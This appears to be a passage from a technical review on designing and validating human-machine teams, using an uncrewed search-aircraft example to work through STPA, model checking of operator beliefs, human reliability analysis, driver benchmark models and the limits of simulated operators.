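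Two naval experts worked through a scenario with both designs as the time pressure rose from low urgency to an acute threat. They did not prefer either design throughout, so the researchers mixed the levels within a single surveillance task. In the mixed design, the software gathers and interprets information at level 6, but the operator can still open the unfiltered data. The software also ranks possible actions, and the operator can overrule the ranking. It carries out routine manoeuvres by itself, such as keeping the boats apart, but needs approval for critical actions. Two more experts tried this version and confirmed that they wanted different levels for different steps.

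The opinions of four experts are enough to suggest a design but not to validate one, and the study did not measure operator performance. Van Tuijn and colleagues list mode confusion as one drawback, since an operator may lose track of which actions need approval. To address this, they propose setting the modes before the mission and locking critical tasks so that nobody can switch them to automatic during it.

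A label on their scale can also obscure what happens when the operator doesn't respond. Level 4 counts as "in the loop", yet the software goes ahead with its own proposal if the operator selects nothing within a set time. Their pattern for "human-approved" execution likewise lets an action proceed once a visible countdown expires. In the search mission, the same label could apply to an aircraft that stays inside its area when the operator is silent and to one that leaves. Levels are useful for a first conversation about a design, but a requirement has to state what the system does without a response.

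### What each party must observe, predict and direct

An authority table shows who may make each decision, but not whether they are equipped to make it. In 2014 Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed Coactive Design, a design method centred on how people and robots depend on each other. Designers derive their requirements from three properties. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other, predictability means it can anticipate what the other will do, and directability means it can influence the other's actions.

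For leaving the area, such an analysis might produce the following list.

| | What the operator needs | What the aircraft's software needs |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | The reason for the request, the fuel left and which lanes are unsearched | Whether the request has reached the screen, and whether the operator is on the radio |
| Predict | Where the aircraft will go outside the area and when it will come back | How long the operator is likely to take to answer |
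| Direct | Ways to refuse, to set a time limit and to recall the aircraft | Ways to sound an alert and to withdraw a request that no longer applies |

The operator who let the aircraft leave with three lanes unsearched had the authority to decide but could not observe which lanes remained. An engineer can find a gap like this at a desk, before any trial, by checking each entry for the display or control that provides it.

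The right-hand column is easy to neglect. If the software can detect that the operator is on the radio, it can send its request earlier or sound an alert. Otherwise it responds the same way whether the operator is busy or absent.

The list does not show which gaps would cause harm, or how. Designers who tried to close all of them would also fill the screen with information the operator seldom needs.

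### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method for finding the harmful gaps. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, so it also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. Traditional safety analyses mostly start from parts that fail and follow the chain of events.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, which can include a failed mission as well as deaths and damage. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. For example, two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard. Inverting it gives the constraint that the aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart.

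Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, with commands running down and feedback running up. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from obedience. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, for example, but a pilot may disobey them to keep a flight safe. Each controller, human or machine, has a process model, its picture of the thing it controls.

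In the third step the analysts take each command and look for unsafe control actions, which are of four kinds:

- The controller does not give a command that is needed.
- The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.
- The controller gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

An unsafe control action always includes a context, because engineers would not build in a command that was dangerous every time. Braking is appropriate after landing but dangerous during a normal take-off. In 2003, the order to bring the Patriot launchers to ready was fatal in automatic mode but would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. Analysts keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail or not suit the situation.

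The last step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) presents Thomas's worked example with the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft that lands on carriers. The software abandons a landing although fuel is too low for another attempt. It estimates the crosswind from the aircraft's sideways slip at altitude and calculates that the wind is too strong. The remote operator has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, expects the aircraft to land and so does not order it to land. When it turns away, the operator requests another landing, which the software will abandon for the same reason. This happens without anything breaking, because the operator and the software have different estimates of the wind and neither has any way to detect the difference.

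### One handover worked through

When the search operator approves a departure, the aircraft takes over deciding its route outside the area. Suppose the losses to prevent are a death in a collision and a failure to rescue the people on a raft. The matching hazards are that the aircraft flies too close to another aircraft (H1) and that the team loses sight of a raft it has found (H2). The approval can be unsafe in all four ways.

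| Kind of unsafe control action | In the search mission | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The operator does not approve a departure when a raft is drifting out and the airspace beyond is clear | H2 |
| Given | The operator approves a departure to the east while helicopters are flying low there | H1 |
| Too late | The approval reaches the aircraft after the software has closed the request | H2 |
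| Lasts too long | The approval stays in force after the camera has lost the raft | H1 |

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) provides a sentence pattern for turning each kind of entry into a requirement. For example, an entry for a command that could come too late becomes "Controller X shall provide command Y within F seconds of G". Applied mechanically here, this pattern gives "The operator shall approve within 20 seconds". Engineers cannot implement that requirement as written, because they can only build equipment that gives the operator those 20 seconds.

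At present it doesn't. With a delay of six seconds each way, 12 of the software's 20 seconds go on transmission, which leaves the operator eight. If *T* is the time for which the software keeps a request open and *d* is the delay each way, the operator has *T* − 2*d* seconds. To give the operator a full 20 seconds, the software must therefore wait for 32. The first requirement follows:

**Requirement 1.** When the link delay is six seconds or less each way, the software shall act on any answer the operator gives within 20 seconds of the request appearing on the screen. The screen shall show whether the aircraft has accepted the answer.

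To test this, an engineer sets the delay to zero, three and six seconds each way and, for each delay, sends approvals 1, 10 and 19 seconds after the request appears. The aircraft must leave its area in all nine cases. The engineer then sends an approval after 21 seconds with the six-second delay, and another after 19 seconds with a seven-second delay. Both reach the aircraft 33 seconds after it sent the request, one second too late. In both cases, the screen must show that the aircraft did not accept the approval, instead of the "approved" that misled the operator before.

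An aircraft flying at 30 metres per second covers 960 metres during the longer wait of 32 seconds, so it must either send its request almost a kilometre before the boundary or circle while it waits.

The approval that lasts too long leads to the second requirement:

**Requirement 2.** The software shall turn the aircraft back towards its area within 10 seconds of the camera losing the object that the operator approved it to follow.

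A tester can check this in a simulator by removing the raft at various moments while the aircraft is outside the boundary, sometimes with the link down, and timing the turn. In some runs the tester should put a patch of debris where the raft was, to see whether the software transfers the permission to the debris.

This requirement still needs a definition of "losing". If the software counts a raft as lost after one second without a detection, the aircraft will turn back whenever a wave hides the raft. If it allows a minute, the aircraft may fly on for 1.8 kilometres towards the helicopters. Engineers can verify that the software follows either rule, but they need trials in realistic seas to find a time limit that suits the mission.

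Neither test checks whether the operator approves the right departures. An approval that sends the aircraft towards the helicopters would pass both, so the team also needs trials with people who must make that judgement.

### An aircraft flown by a neural network

Bowers, of the US Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used STPA on a real aircraft, the XQ-58A. In July 2023, the XQ-58A became the first uncrewed aircraft in the US military's largest size class to fly a test under the control of machine-learning software. A neural network, trained in simulation by trial and error, set the aircraft's roll rate, throttle and acceleration. The aircraft and the network came from separate programmes.

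Control could pass among a remote pilot, a conventional autopilot and the network during a single flight. The aircraft would fly in both civil and restricted airspace, with at least one crewed aircraft nearby to observe it, according to the paper's abstract in MIT AeroAstro's *"Safety implications of autonomous vehicles" wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. The team did the analysis after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments and before the flight test.

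The aircraft already had several layers of protection. Limiters clipped each command from the network to a safe range, and an automatic mechanism disabled the network if the aircraft exceeded set speeds or heights. The network's developers had trained it to stay within limits. It could also disable itself, and the remote pilot could disable it at any time. The analysts treated the network as a black box that might do anything at any moment, and examined whether these protections could handle whatever it did. Bowers and Thomas report three sessions of four, five and two days, and the first two included training in the method.

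The limiters checked each command separately, so they would not stop a dangerous combination of commands that were each within limits. They also ignored earlier commands and could let the network rock the aircraft back and forth more and more violently. Testers could not easily change the automatic mechanism's thresholds, so they could test it only by flying up to the real limits.

The analysts found that the remote pilot's display could show "autonomy mode" as on when the network was not flying the aircraft. The abstract describes potentially catastrophic scenarios in which people were confused about whether the pilot or the network was in control. Bowers and Thomas recommended an unambiguous indication of the network's status. The aircraft also had a scripted manoeuvre meant to level it and steady its speed before the pilot took over, but the analysts found that this manoeuvre introduced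 its own risks.

According to the Department of Defense, the team found 50 additional safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the mandated reviews had missed a lot. It is weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, because any careful second review might have found some of the same issues. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook, so he is not a neutral judge of the method.

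The 49 changes were to procedures because the aircraft's design was already fixed. Bowers and Thomas call some of the remedies "band-aids" and recommend using STPA during design. An earlier project, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs et al., 2022), produced requirements. It analysed a ground station, a crewed lead aircraft and an uncrewed wingman. A neural network flew the wingman under runtime assurance, in which a simpler, trusted monitor can override it.

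### Limits, teams and earlier analysis

STPA does not estimate probabilities. It can show that an approval may arrive too late, but not how often, so it cannot show that the search team meets its limit of one failure in 1,000. Analysts can rank the problems it finds by the losses they lead to, but must estimate their frequencies another way.

The Department of Defense warns that the quality of an analysis varies widely with the analysts' skill in the method and with whether subject experts take part. Bowers and Thomas advise setting aside at least five days for a detailed analysis and inviting the test team, the operators and specialists in the system. A project with enough resources could have two groups analyse the same handovers separately. If their lists of unsafe handovers differ widely, neither is likely to be complete. In civil aviation, a report from the US Federal Aviation Administration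 (FAA) describes a joint effort to learn STPA and assess its use in aviation safety.

The search for unsafe control actions examines one command at a time, but two decisions that are each reasonable alone can also cause harm together. The three lanes went unsearched because the aircraft changed its route and the operator used the ship, either of which would have been sound without the other. The Department of Defense points to two extensions of STPA for such cases. Kip Johnson's *Systems-Theoretic Safety Analyses Extended for Coordination* (2017) addresses coordination between controllers, especially how they divide authority and how predictable they are to one another. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024) addresses teams of controllers that work together.

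Some risks come from the machine's advice, before anyone gives a command. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for these risks early in design. Analysts draw the operator's and the machine's activities side by side, each as an OODA loop, and mark every point where information crosses between them. At each crossing, they consider how the machine's output could go wrong, for example by being biased or changing sharply after a small change in the input. They also consider whether the person might ignore the output or use it in a way its designers did not intend. Then they adapt these general failures to the application and trace their causes and effects through the diagram.

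The paper's example is a hypothetical air traffic control system whose software recommends a landing order. It is based on a December 2023 incident in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. If the software's recommendations keep changing or take too long to understand, controllers may stop reading them and miss good advice, or accept them without understanding and follow bad advice.

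The same problem could arise in the search mission if the software's suggestion for a contact kept switching between "raft" and "debris" as waves passed over the object. An operator who waited for the suggestion to settle could miss the 20-second limit for leaving the area. The designers could make the software hold each suggestion until the evidence had favoured another for several seconds, but a wrong suggestion would then also stay on the screen longer. Larwood and colleagues say that their method is not exhaustive and does not replace established human-factors and safety engineering. They illustrate it only on paper, so it has not yet been shown to find faults in a real team.

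## Modelling how the operator will reason and act

Trials of how well operators judge departures are slow. The search team has to fly for 250 hours to receive 1,000 requests, so comparing four screen designs with 1,000 requests each would take 1,000 hours. Some situations are too dangerous to stage, such as an approval that sends the aircraft among real helicopters. Others are so rare that trials with people are a slow, expensive and inefficient way to find them, according to the research review *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013).

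Testers use operator models, formal, computational or statistical descriptions of how an operator perceives, reasons and acts. A model is useful only if it resembles real operators in the respect that matters for the question being studied. Researchers have checked some kinds of model against people much more thoroughly than others.

### A pilot's beliefs about an autopilot

In model checking, a program searches every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. If it finds a state that breaks a stated rule, it prints the steps that led there. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

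One crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain set that height, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that ends a climb at the chosen height. As the aircraft approached 5,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling off and left nothing armed to stop the climb. The captain noticed that the aircraft was still climbing only as it passed 5,000 feet, concluded that the capture had never armed, and levelled off at about 5,500.

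Rushby described the autopilot with two variables, its climb mode and whether the capture was armed. A third variable recorded whether the pilot believed the capture was on. Rushby assumed a plausible belief instead of interviewing pilots. In it, the capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the chosen height or the pilot switches it off. A short rule described the effect of each event, such as pressing a button or nearing the chosen height. The property to check was that the pilot believes the capture is on exactly when the autopilot will stop the climb, because either the capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off.

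The program tried the rules in different orders and found a violation in about a quarter of a second. The violation was the same sequence as the incident in the simulator: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the height, and the pilot selects a rate of climb.

Leveson and Palmer had analysed the same incident by hand and suggested keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its target height. When Rushby made that change, the program found a new mismatch, because the button for holding the present height now disarmed the capture without the pilot expecting it. After he corrected this, the program found another mismatch, in which a second press of the capture button during levelling off disarmed the capture but the aircraft kept levelling off. After one more change, the program explored all seven reachable states and found no mismatch.

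He then made the pilot forgetful by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment, which produced many violations. Next he added a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. None of the pilot's actions then led to a surprise. That result depends on the pilot always looking at the light, which a model checker can't establish.

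The study's only comparison with people was the one incident, which Rushby knew about in advance. He also wrote that he had no idea whether his description matched the real autopilot. These limitations matter less than they might seem, because he was looking for faults, not trying to prove there were none. Designers should re-examine a design that contradicts a belief a sensible pilot might hold, even if not every pilot holds it. The approach does not cover pilots who are overloaded or who recall the wrong procedure.

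### The same search on the sea mission

Suppose engineers have built Requirement 2 into the search aircraft, so that it turns back within 10 seconds of losing the raft it has permission to follow. The software counts the raft as lost whenever its own image tracker is not following it. The operator may take control of the camera at any time, which switches the tracker off.

Three variables describe the team, each with two values. The aircraft is either searching its area or following a raft outside it. Either the software or the operator controls the camera. The operator believes that the aircraft is searching or that it is following. Together these make eight combinations, and five events can change them:

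- The operator approves a departure, and the aircraft starts to follow the raft.
- The operator takes the camera.
- The operator gives the camera back.
- The tracker loses the raft, the aircraft turns back to its search, and the screen reports it.
- The tracker has been off for 10 seconds, and the aircraft turns back to its search without a report.

The property is that the operator believes the aircraft is following a raft if and only if it is. A search from the normal starting state finds a violation after three events.

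| Step | Event | Aircraft | Camera | Operator believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | Searching | Software | Searching |
| 1 | The operator approves a departure | Following | Software | Following |
| 2 | The operator takes the camera for a closer look at the raft | Following | Operator | Following |
| 3 | The tracker has been off for 10 seconds | Searching | Operator | Following |

The operator can still see the raft in the picture and has no reason to suspect that the aircraft has turned away. Six of the eight combinations can occur, and two of those six break the property. The earlier test of Requirement 2 would not reveal the fault, because in that test the engineer removes the raft and nobody touches the camera.

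One fix is to stop the software from counting the raft as lost while the operator controls the camera. Only four combinations can then occur, and the property holds in all of them. But if the operator loses sight of the raft while steering the camera, the aircraft will now stay outside its area under an approval that should have ended. The search cannot detect this danger because the model has no variable for whether the raft is in view.

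The engineers could instead keep the automatic turn and announce it on the screen. The property then holds, but only if the model assumes that the operator always notices the announcement. A trial can test this assumption by measuring how often operators miss the announcement while they are busy steering the camera.

### Tasks, goals and ordinary slips

Bolton and colleagues sort this work by how much of the person a model includes. The simplest models describe only the screen and controls. One such analysis of an infusion pump found that a function key could replace the message showing that medicine was flowing. This might confuse an operator, but a model that leaves out the operator cannot show that it will. Other models add the operator's beliefs about the machine, as Rushby's did, or the operator's knowledge of how to use it to reach a goal.

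Task models describe what people do. The analyst breaks each goal into activities and then into single actions, and states when each may begin. Bolton and colleagues describe a model of a driver with cruise control who has to keep to a chosen speed, deal with merging traffic and respond to a traffic light. The property was that the car must never be at the junction, still moving, when the light is red. The model checker found a path that broke it:

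1. The driver reaches the chosen speed and switches on the cruise control.
2. Another car merges, and the driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
3. The light turns red, and the driver lifts off the accelerator to slow down.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it and goes through the red light.

The driver's actions are all everyday ones. Analysts can also use software to insert up to a set number of errors, such as skipped or repeated actions, into a task model. This shows which errors would be dangerous without analysts having to guess them first, but it doesn't explain their psychological causes.

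Cognitive models are meant to explain why a person acts as they do, using rules for how people pick goals, choose actions and decide that a job is finished. In a model of a cash machine, the user's main goal is to get money, and the user may leave once they have it. The analysis found that the user could leave without the card. When the researchers changed the machine to return the card before giving out the money, they could prove that this error no longer occurred in the model.

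The number of states grows very quickly as analysts add detail, so these models stay small. At the time of the 2013 review, the available techniques could handle at most about six continuous quantities, such as speed or height. Little or no work had used them to derive measures such as workload or trust. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) add in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* that engineers may have to redo the proofs about a system after any change to it. Even an exhaustive search covers only the states in the model, so it could miss scenarios that arise in the real mission.

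Bolton and colleagues recommend using model checking to find suspicious situations and then putting people in them. Some researchers have also let people operate a running version of a formal model and compared their actions with those in the task model. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to look for surprises in how pilots and automation interact. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people dress, lists a project that used model checking, simulation and physical experiments to study a manufacturing handover between a person and a robot. Where the three methods agree, the result depends less on the simplifications of any one of them.

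### A pilot and a software copilot verified together

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) models a human pilot and a software copilot that would fly an air taxi together. The aircraft has three position sensors, which use satellite signals, lasers and measurements of the aircraft's own motion. Tall buildings can disturb the satellite signals. The copilot treats a sensor as reliable if the position it reports is close enough to that reported by at least one other sensor. If the sensor in use becomes unreliable, the copilot alerts the pilot and recommends another. The pilot agrees or disagrees, and makes the final decision.

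The researchers gave each part of the team a contract, a precise statement of how it will behave. A program then checked whether the contracts together guaranteed the desired properties, without examining how each part worked inside. The pilot's contract was to answer "agree" or "disagree" exactly one time step after an alert and at no other time. It did not require the answer to be right. The researchers acknowledged that nobody can place requirements on a person as such. They proposed checking the expected behaviour in a simulator, or enforcing some of it through the controls, for example by disabling the button that aborts a landing when the aircraft is not landing.

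They proved nine properties of the team, four of which add little. One of the four is that the pilot responds to alerts, which is almost what the contract assumes. The other three are that no sensor can be the only reliable one, which follows from the definition of "reliable", since agreement always involves two sensors. The remaining five properties are more informative. One is that if the pilot disagrees with an alert, the sensor in use does not change. Another is that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed with the alert, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available a moment before.

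The proof therefore shows that the design respects the pilot's authority, but not that the aircraft navigates safely. If the pilot wrongly rejects an alert, the aircraft can keep relying on a faulty sensor while all nine properties still hold.

The copilot was written in Soar, a system for building software that reasons with rules. The researchers translated its code automatically for a second model checker and ran 24 checks for the sensor problem and 26 for an aborted landing. They found nine errors: five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot, which had the pilot choosing a landing site one step too late. In one of the design errors, the code did not check that a sensor was reliable before the copilot recommended it, although the copilot's requirements included this condition. The proof about the team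 relied on those requirements, so it did not apply to the program as written.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues left the operator's late and missing answers to future work. Engineers could use the same method on the search mission to prove that the aircraft never leaves its area without approval. But if they assumed that the operator always answers in time, they would exclude the missed answers that count toward the mission's requirement.

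### Simulating how a person thinks and how long it takes

A cognitive architecture is a program based on findings about human thought, with a fixed structure for memory, perception and action. To model a particular job, an analyst adds the knowledge and rules the job needs. In ACT-R, one of the best-known architectures, a rule normally takes about 50 milliseconds to run, and a fact takes longer to recall if the simulated person has used it rarely or not recently. The model produces a sequence of actions with a time for each.

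For the search mission, the analyst would add rules for reading a request, looking at the map, recalling why the boundary exists and pressing a button. The program would then simulate many runs, with and without radio calls, to estimate how often the operator takes more than 20 seconds to answer.

Such estimates can be accurate for skilled, repetitive work. Gray, John and Atwood (1993) used a related method, which adds up the times of small mental and physical steps, to compare two workstations for telephone operators. The model predicted that the new workstation would be a few per cent slower, although the manufacturer expected it to be faster, and a field trial with working operators confirmed the prediction. Salvucci (2006) built a model of a driver in ACT-R and compared its behaviour with that of people in a driving simulator when keeping in lane, taking curves and changing lanes.

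This record gives weaker support for predicting an operator's judgement in unfamiliar situations. A model can also match people on one measure and differ from them on another, as happened with the synthetic pilot, an ACT-R program. Engineers often use Soar to build machine teammates, as in the air taxi, but checking that a Soar copilot meets its requirements gives no evidence that a human pilot thinks as Soar does.

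### Estimating how often people make mistakes

Human reliability analysis developed mainly in the nuclear industry, to estimate the probability that a person will fail at a given task. SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and published in 2005, starts from a basic error probability, *P*₀. This is 0.01 for working out what is happening and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies it by a number for each of eight conditions, including the time available, stress, complexity and training:

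*P* = *P*₀ × *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*₈

A search operator deciding on a departure has to work out what is happening, so the basic probability, *P*₀, is 0.01, which is already 10 times the required limit of one bad answer in 1,000. High stress doubles it, and a moderately complex situation doubles it again. If the other six conditions are normal, their multipliers are 1 and the result is 0.04, or 40 bad answers in 1,000. An analyst who judged the stress to be normal would get 20 in 1,000.

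These numbers should worry the designers, but they were not measured on the search team. The method was designed for nuclear plants, where crews work together and follow written procedures. Here it is best used to compare designs and identify which conditions to improve first.

The International HRA Empirical Study compared predictions from several methods with the performance of 14 crews in the Halden Reactor Project's control-room simulator in Norway. The crews faced emergencies that included a ruptured steam-generator tube, and 13 teams of analysts made the predictions without seeing how the crews had done. Estimates for the same action often differed by a factor of 10 or more. In a later study in the United States, more than one team applied each method, and analysts using the same method could also disagree considerably.

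Fourteen crews are too few to confirm a failure rate of one in 1,000. Comparing the analysts' predictions with the crews' performance was better at showing whether the analysts had ranked the tasks correctly by difficulty and foreseen why crews would struggle. As with STPA, two groups of analysts should work separately, and testers should report how much their answers differ.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

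Regulators can also use a model of a person to set the minimum standard for a machine. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves at SAE level 3. It has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) explains that, under the regulation, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The regulation defines such a driver with two models, one based on reaction time.

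When another car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the reaction-time driver starts to assess the risk, which takes 0.4 seconds. Braking begins 0.75 seconds after that and builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and another car cuts in ahead of it at 36 kilometres an hour. The gap closes at 6.67 metres per second. It shrinks by 7.7 metres before the reference driver brakes, 3.5 metres while the braking builds up and 1.3 metres more before the speeds match, a total of 12.5 metres. If the gap was longer than that when the driver began to assess the risk, the driver avoids the collision, and the automated car must avoid it too. If it was shorter, the collision counts as one that a careful driver could not have prevented.

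The result is sensitive to the reaction time. A driver who took half a second longer would need 15.8 metres. A machine that hit a car cutting in at 14 metres would pass if compared with this slower driver, although it fails against the regulation's driver. The parameters therefore determine which crashes the regulation excuses, so they ought to rest on good evidence about people.

That evidence is mixed. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) applied both of the regulation's models to 38 near-crashes in which a car had cut in, and found that the models behaved rather differently from the human drivers. It concluded that such models need substantial improvement if regulations are to include them, and in particular that they should reflect how urgent a situation is. The regulation sets its benchmarks in three types of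 scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) points out that the regulation assumes particular ways of reducing each type to a few numbers. A poor choice of method could give misleading results even if the driver model were perfect.

The reference driver also differs from the person in the driver's seat. It sets a standard for the car's own driving and doesn't predict how well someone who has been reading will take over on request. A car could handle every cut-in as well as the reference driver and still hand over control badly.

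*Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (Connected Automated Driving, August 2026) announced driver models from the European project BERTHA that aim to represent the diversity of human driving. Their value for approving cars will depend on how they perform in tests like the one with near-crashes.

### Models that learn from people's choices

Researchers can train a model on records of a person's behaviour instead of writing rules for it, but good training data are not enough to make the model realistic. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) trained an existing driver model on each of 3,279 lane changes by human drivers, then put it in the same situation as the driver it had learned from. The model crashed or left the road in 41.7 per cent of cases, and in the rest it kept unrealistic safety margins. This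 was a fairly easy test, because the human drivers' own behaviour was available for comparison throughout. An automated car that used this model to predict what nearby drivers will do would often predict manoeuvres that no reasonable driver would make.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes a much larger attempt, called Centaur. Binz and colleagues trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 participants made more than 10 million choices. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur gives a probability for each possible next choice. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants left out of its training data better than established psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed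 a task's cover story or structure.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a model of human thinking. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers points out that Centaur can recall far longer strings of digits than any person. Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order always to give one particular answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur's choices still largely matched those of the original participants. This suggests that it relies partly on patterns in the records and takes too little account of the task itself. That would be a serious weakness in a stand-in for the search operator, because testers would want to know how behaviour changes when they change the instructions or the screen. Centaur was also trained largely on laboratory tasks that have little in common with supervising an aircraft while answering the radio.

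Ordinary language models can also simulate people. Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The model matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as they matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated survey answers could have roughly the right average but vary less than real people's, and that they changed with the wording of the prompt.

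Too little variation is a particular problem when the requirement is at most one failure in 1,000, because failures that rare come from unusual operators and bad moments. A simulated operator that behaves like the average person will make the team look safer than it is. Opinion surveys also involve no deadline, fatigue or competing work. For now, testers can reasonably use language models to rehearse a trial, for example to find confusing messages or untested branches in the software, but they should not count the models' answers as evidence of how often operators fail.

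### Which model suits which question

The table matches common validation questions to the kinds of model. The last column shows what testers still have to find out from people.

| Question | Suitable model | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Can the operator's picture of the machine become wrong? | Mental model with model checking | Whether operators hold the assumed belief, and whether they notice the display |
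| Can normal work, or a simple slip, lead to harm? | Task model with model checking | How often operators follow the dangerous path |
| Does the team respect its rules on authority? | Contracts for operator and machine | Whether operators answer on time and correctly |
| How long will a practised operator take? | Cognitive architecture | Times under real workload and in unfamiliar situations |
| Which tasks are most prone to error, and why? | Human reliability analysis | The actual error rate |
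| Does the machine react at least as well as a careful person? | Reference driver | Whether the parameters match careful drivers, and how well the driver takes over |
| What will people probably choose in a familiar kind of task? | Model trained on human choices | Whether the prediction holds for this console and these operators |
| Which messages or branches should the team try before a trial? | Language model as a stand-in operator | All evidence about performance |

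## Why a model of the operator cannot guarantee that all scenarios are covered

Suppose the engineers of the search mission choose a suitable model for each of these questions, and every check passes. They might then claim that their analysis covers every scenario the team will meet. The following argument explains why they could not support that claim:

1. A proof or simulation covers only the behaviour that its model can produce.
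2. Analysts build a realistic operator model from a finite record of people in known situations.
3. Real operators also act on reasons and information that the model leaves out.
4. Operators change their behaviour once they work with the machine, so the record stops describing them.
5. Checking the model against new data makes the record longer but leaves the problems in steps 2 to 4.

If these steps are right, no realistic operator model can guarantee full coverage, though it can still help to find faults.

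### What a finite record can support

Step 1 is true by definition, but alone it does little to undermine a guarantee of coverage, because a model can also produce more behaviour than any real person would. For example, a simulated operator that may press any button at any moment covers every button press a real operator could make. Coverage becomes a problem when analysts want the model to behave like a person, which is why step 2 refers to realistic models.

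Bridge designers test only a finite number of steel samples, but they have a well-tested theory for loads that nobody has tried. There is no comparable theory of operators, so step 2 applies to them. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a review for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, concluded that no valid method or data source can reliably predict what pilots will do in actual operations, despite many attempts. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) found ways to assess a team's decisions in a specific scenario, but no theory for assessing them in general. Better science could weaken step 2, but it has not done so yet.

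Response times show how poorly a record from one situation predicts behaviour in another. Cardosi and colleagues collected these results from flight simulators:

| What the pilots had to respond to | How they responded |
|---|---|
| An alert that required immediate action (early 1980s) | About 8 to 11 seconds: 2 to 3 to notice it, 5 to 6 to decide and 1 to 2 to begin acting |
| A collision-avoidance instruction (1989) | 1 to 7 seconds |
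| A collision-avoidance instruction after 40 seconds' warning of the conflict (1990) | Less than 2 seconds |
| An autopilot that unexpectedly levelled off during a descent (2015) | 7 of 16 pilots understood and slowed down, after 18 seconds on average; the other 9 did not |

A model fitted to any one row would predict the others badly. The last row is the most troubling because more than half of the pilots did not respond correctly, so they had no correct response time to measure.

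### A survivor on the radio

Step 3 can defeat a proof even when operators behave sensibly. Suppose the engineers have a record of 400 requests to leave the search area. Fuel was low in 60 of them, meaning the aircraft was within ten minutes' flying of its reserve, and the operators refused all 60. The engineers therefore make their operator model refuse whenever fuel is low. An approved departure lasts at most ten minutes, so a model checker can prove that the aircraft will always be back inside the search area by the time its fuel falls to the reserve.

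The engineers rely on this proof to set the fuel reserve, the level at which the aircraft flies home whatever the operator wants. They choose enough fuel to reach base from the farthest point of the area, plus two minutes' flying.

One evening, when its fuel is low, the aircraft requests approval to follow a drifting object out of its area. The operator approves, having just heard by radio that a ship's crew has seen a survivor near the object. The location is clear of the helicopters, but it is 6 kilometres farther from base than any point in the area. The aircraft arrives just as its fuel falls to the reserve, and turns for home. At 30 metres per second, the additional 6 kilometres take 200 seconds, and the reserve has a margin of only 120 seconds. The aircraft comes down in the sea 2.4 kilometres short of its base.

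The model failed because none of the 60 low-fuel requests in the record had coincided with news of a survivor, so it had no variable for such news. The proof contained no mistake, and the operator may have been right to put a person's life before an uncrewed aircraft.

The engineers can add that variable. Another operator might then approve because the fuel gauge read low on the last three flights and the ground crew found plenty in the tank each time. A third might approve because a coastguard officer gave a direct order. Each addition covers one more reason, but nobody can show that the list of reasons is complete.

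### People adapt to the machine

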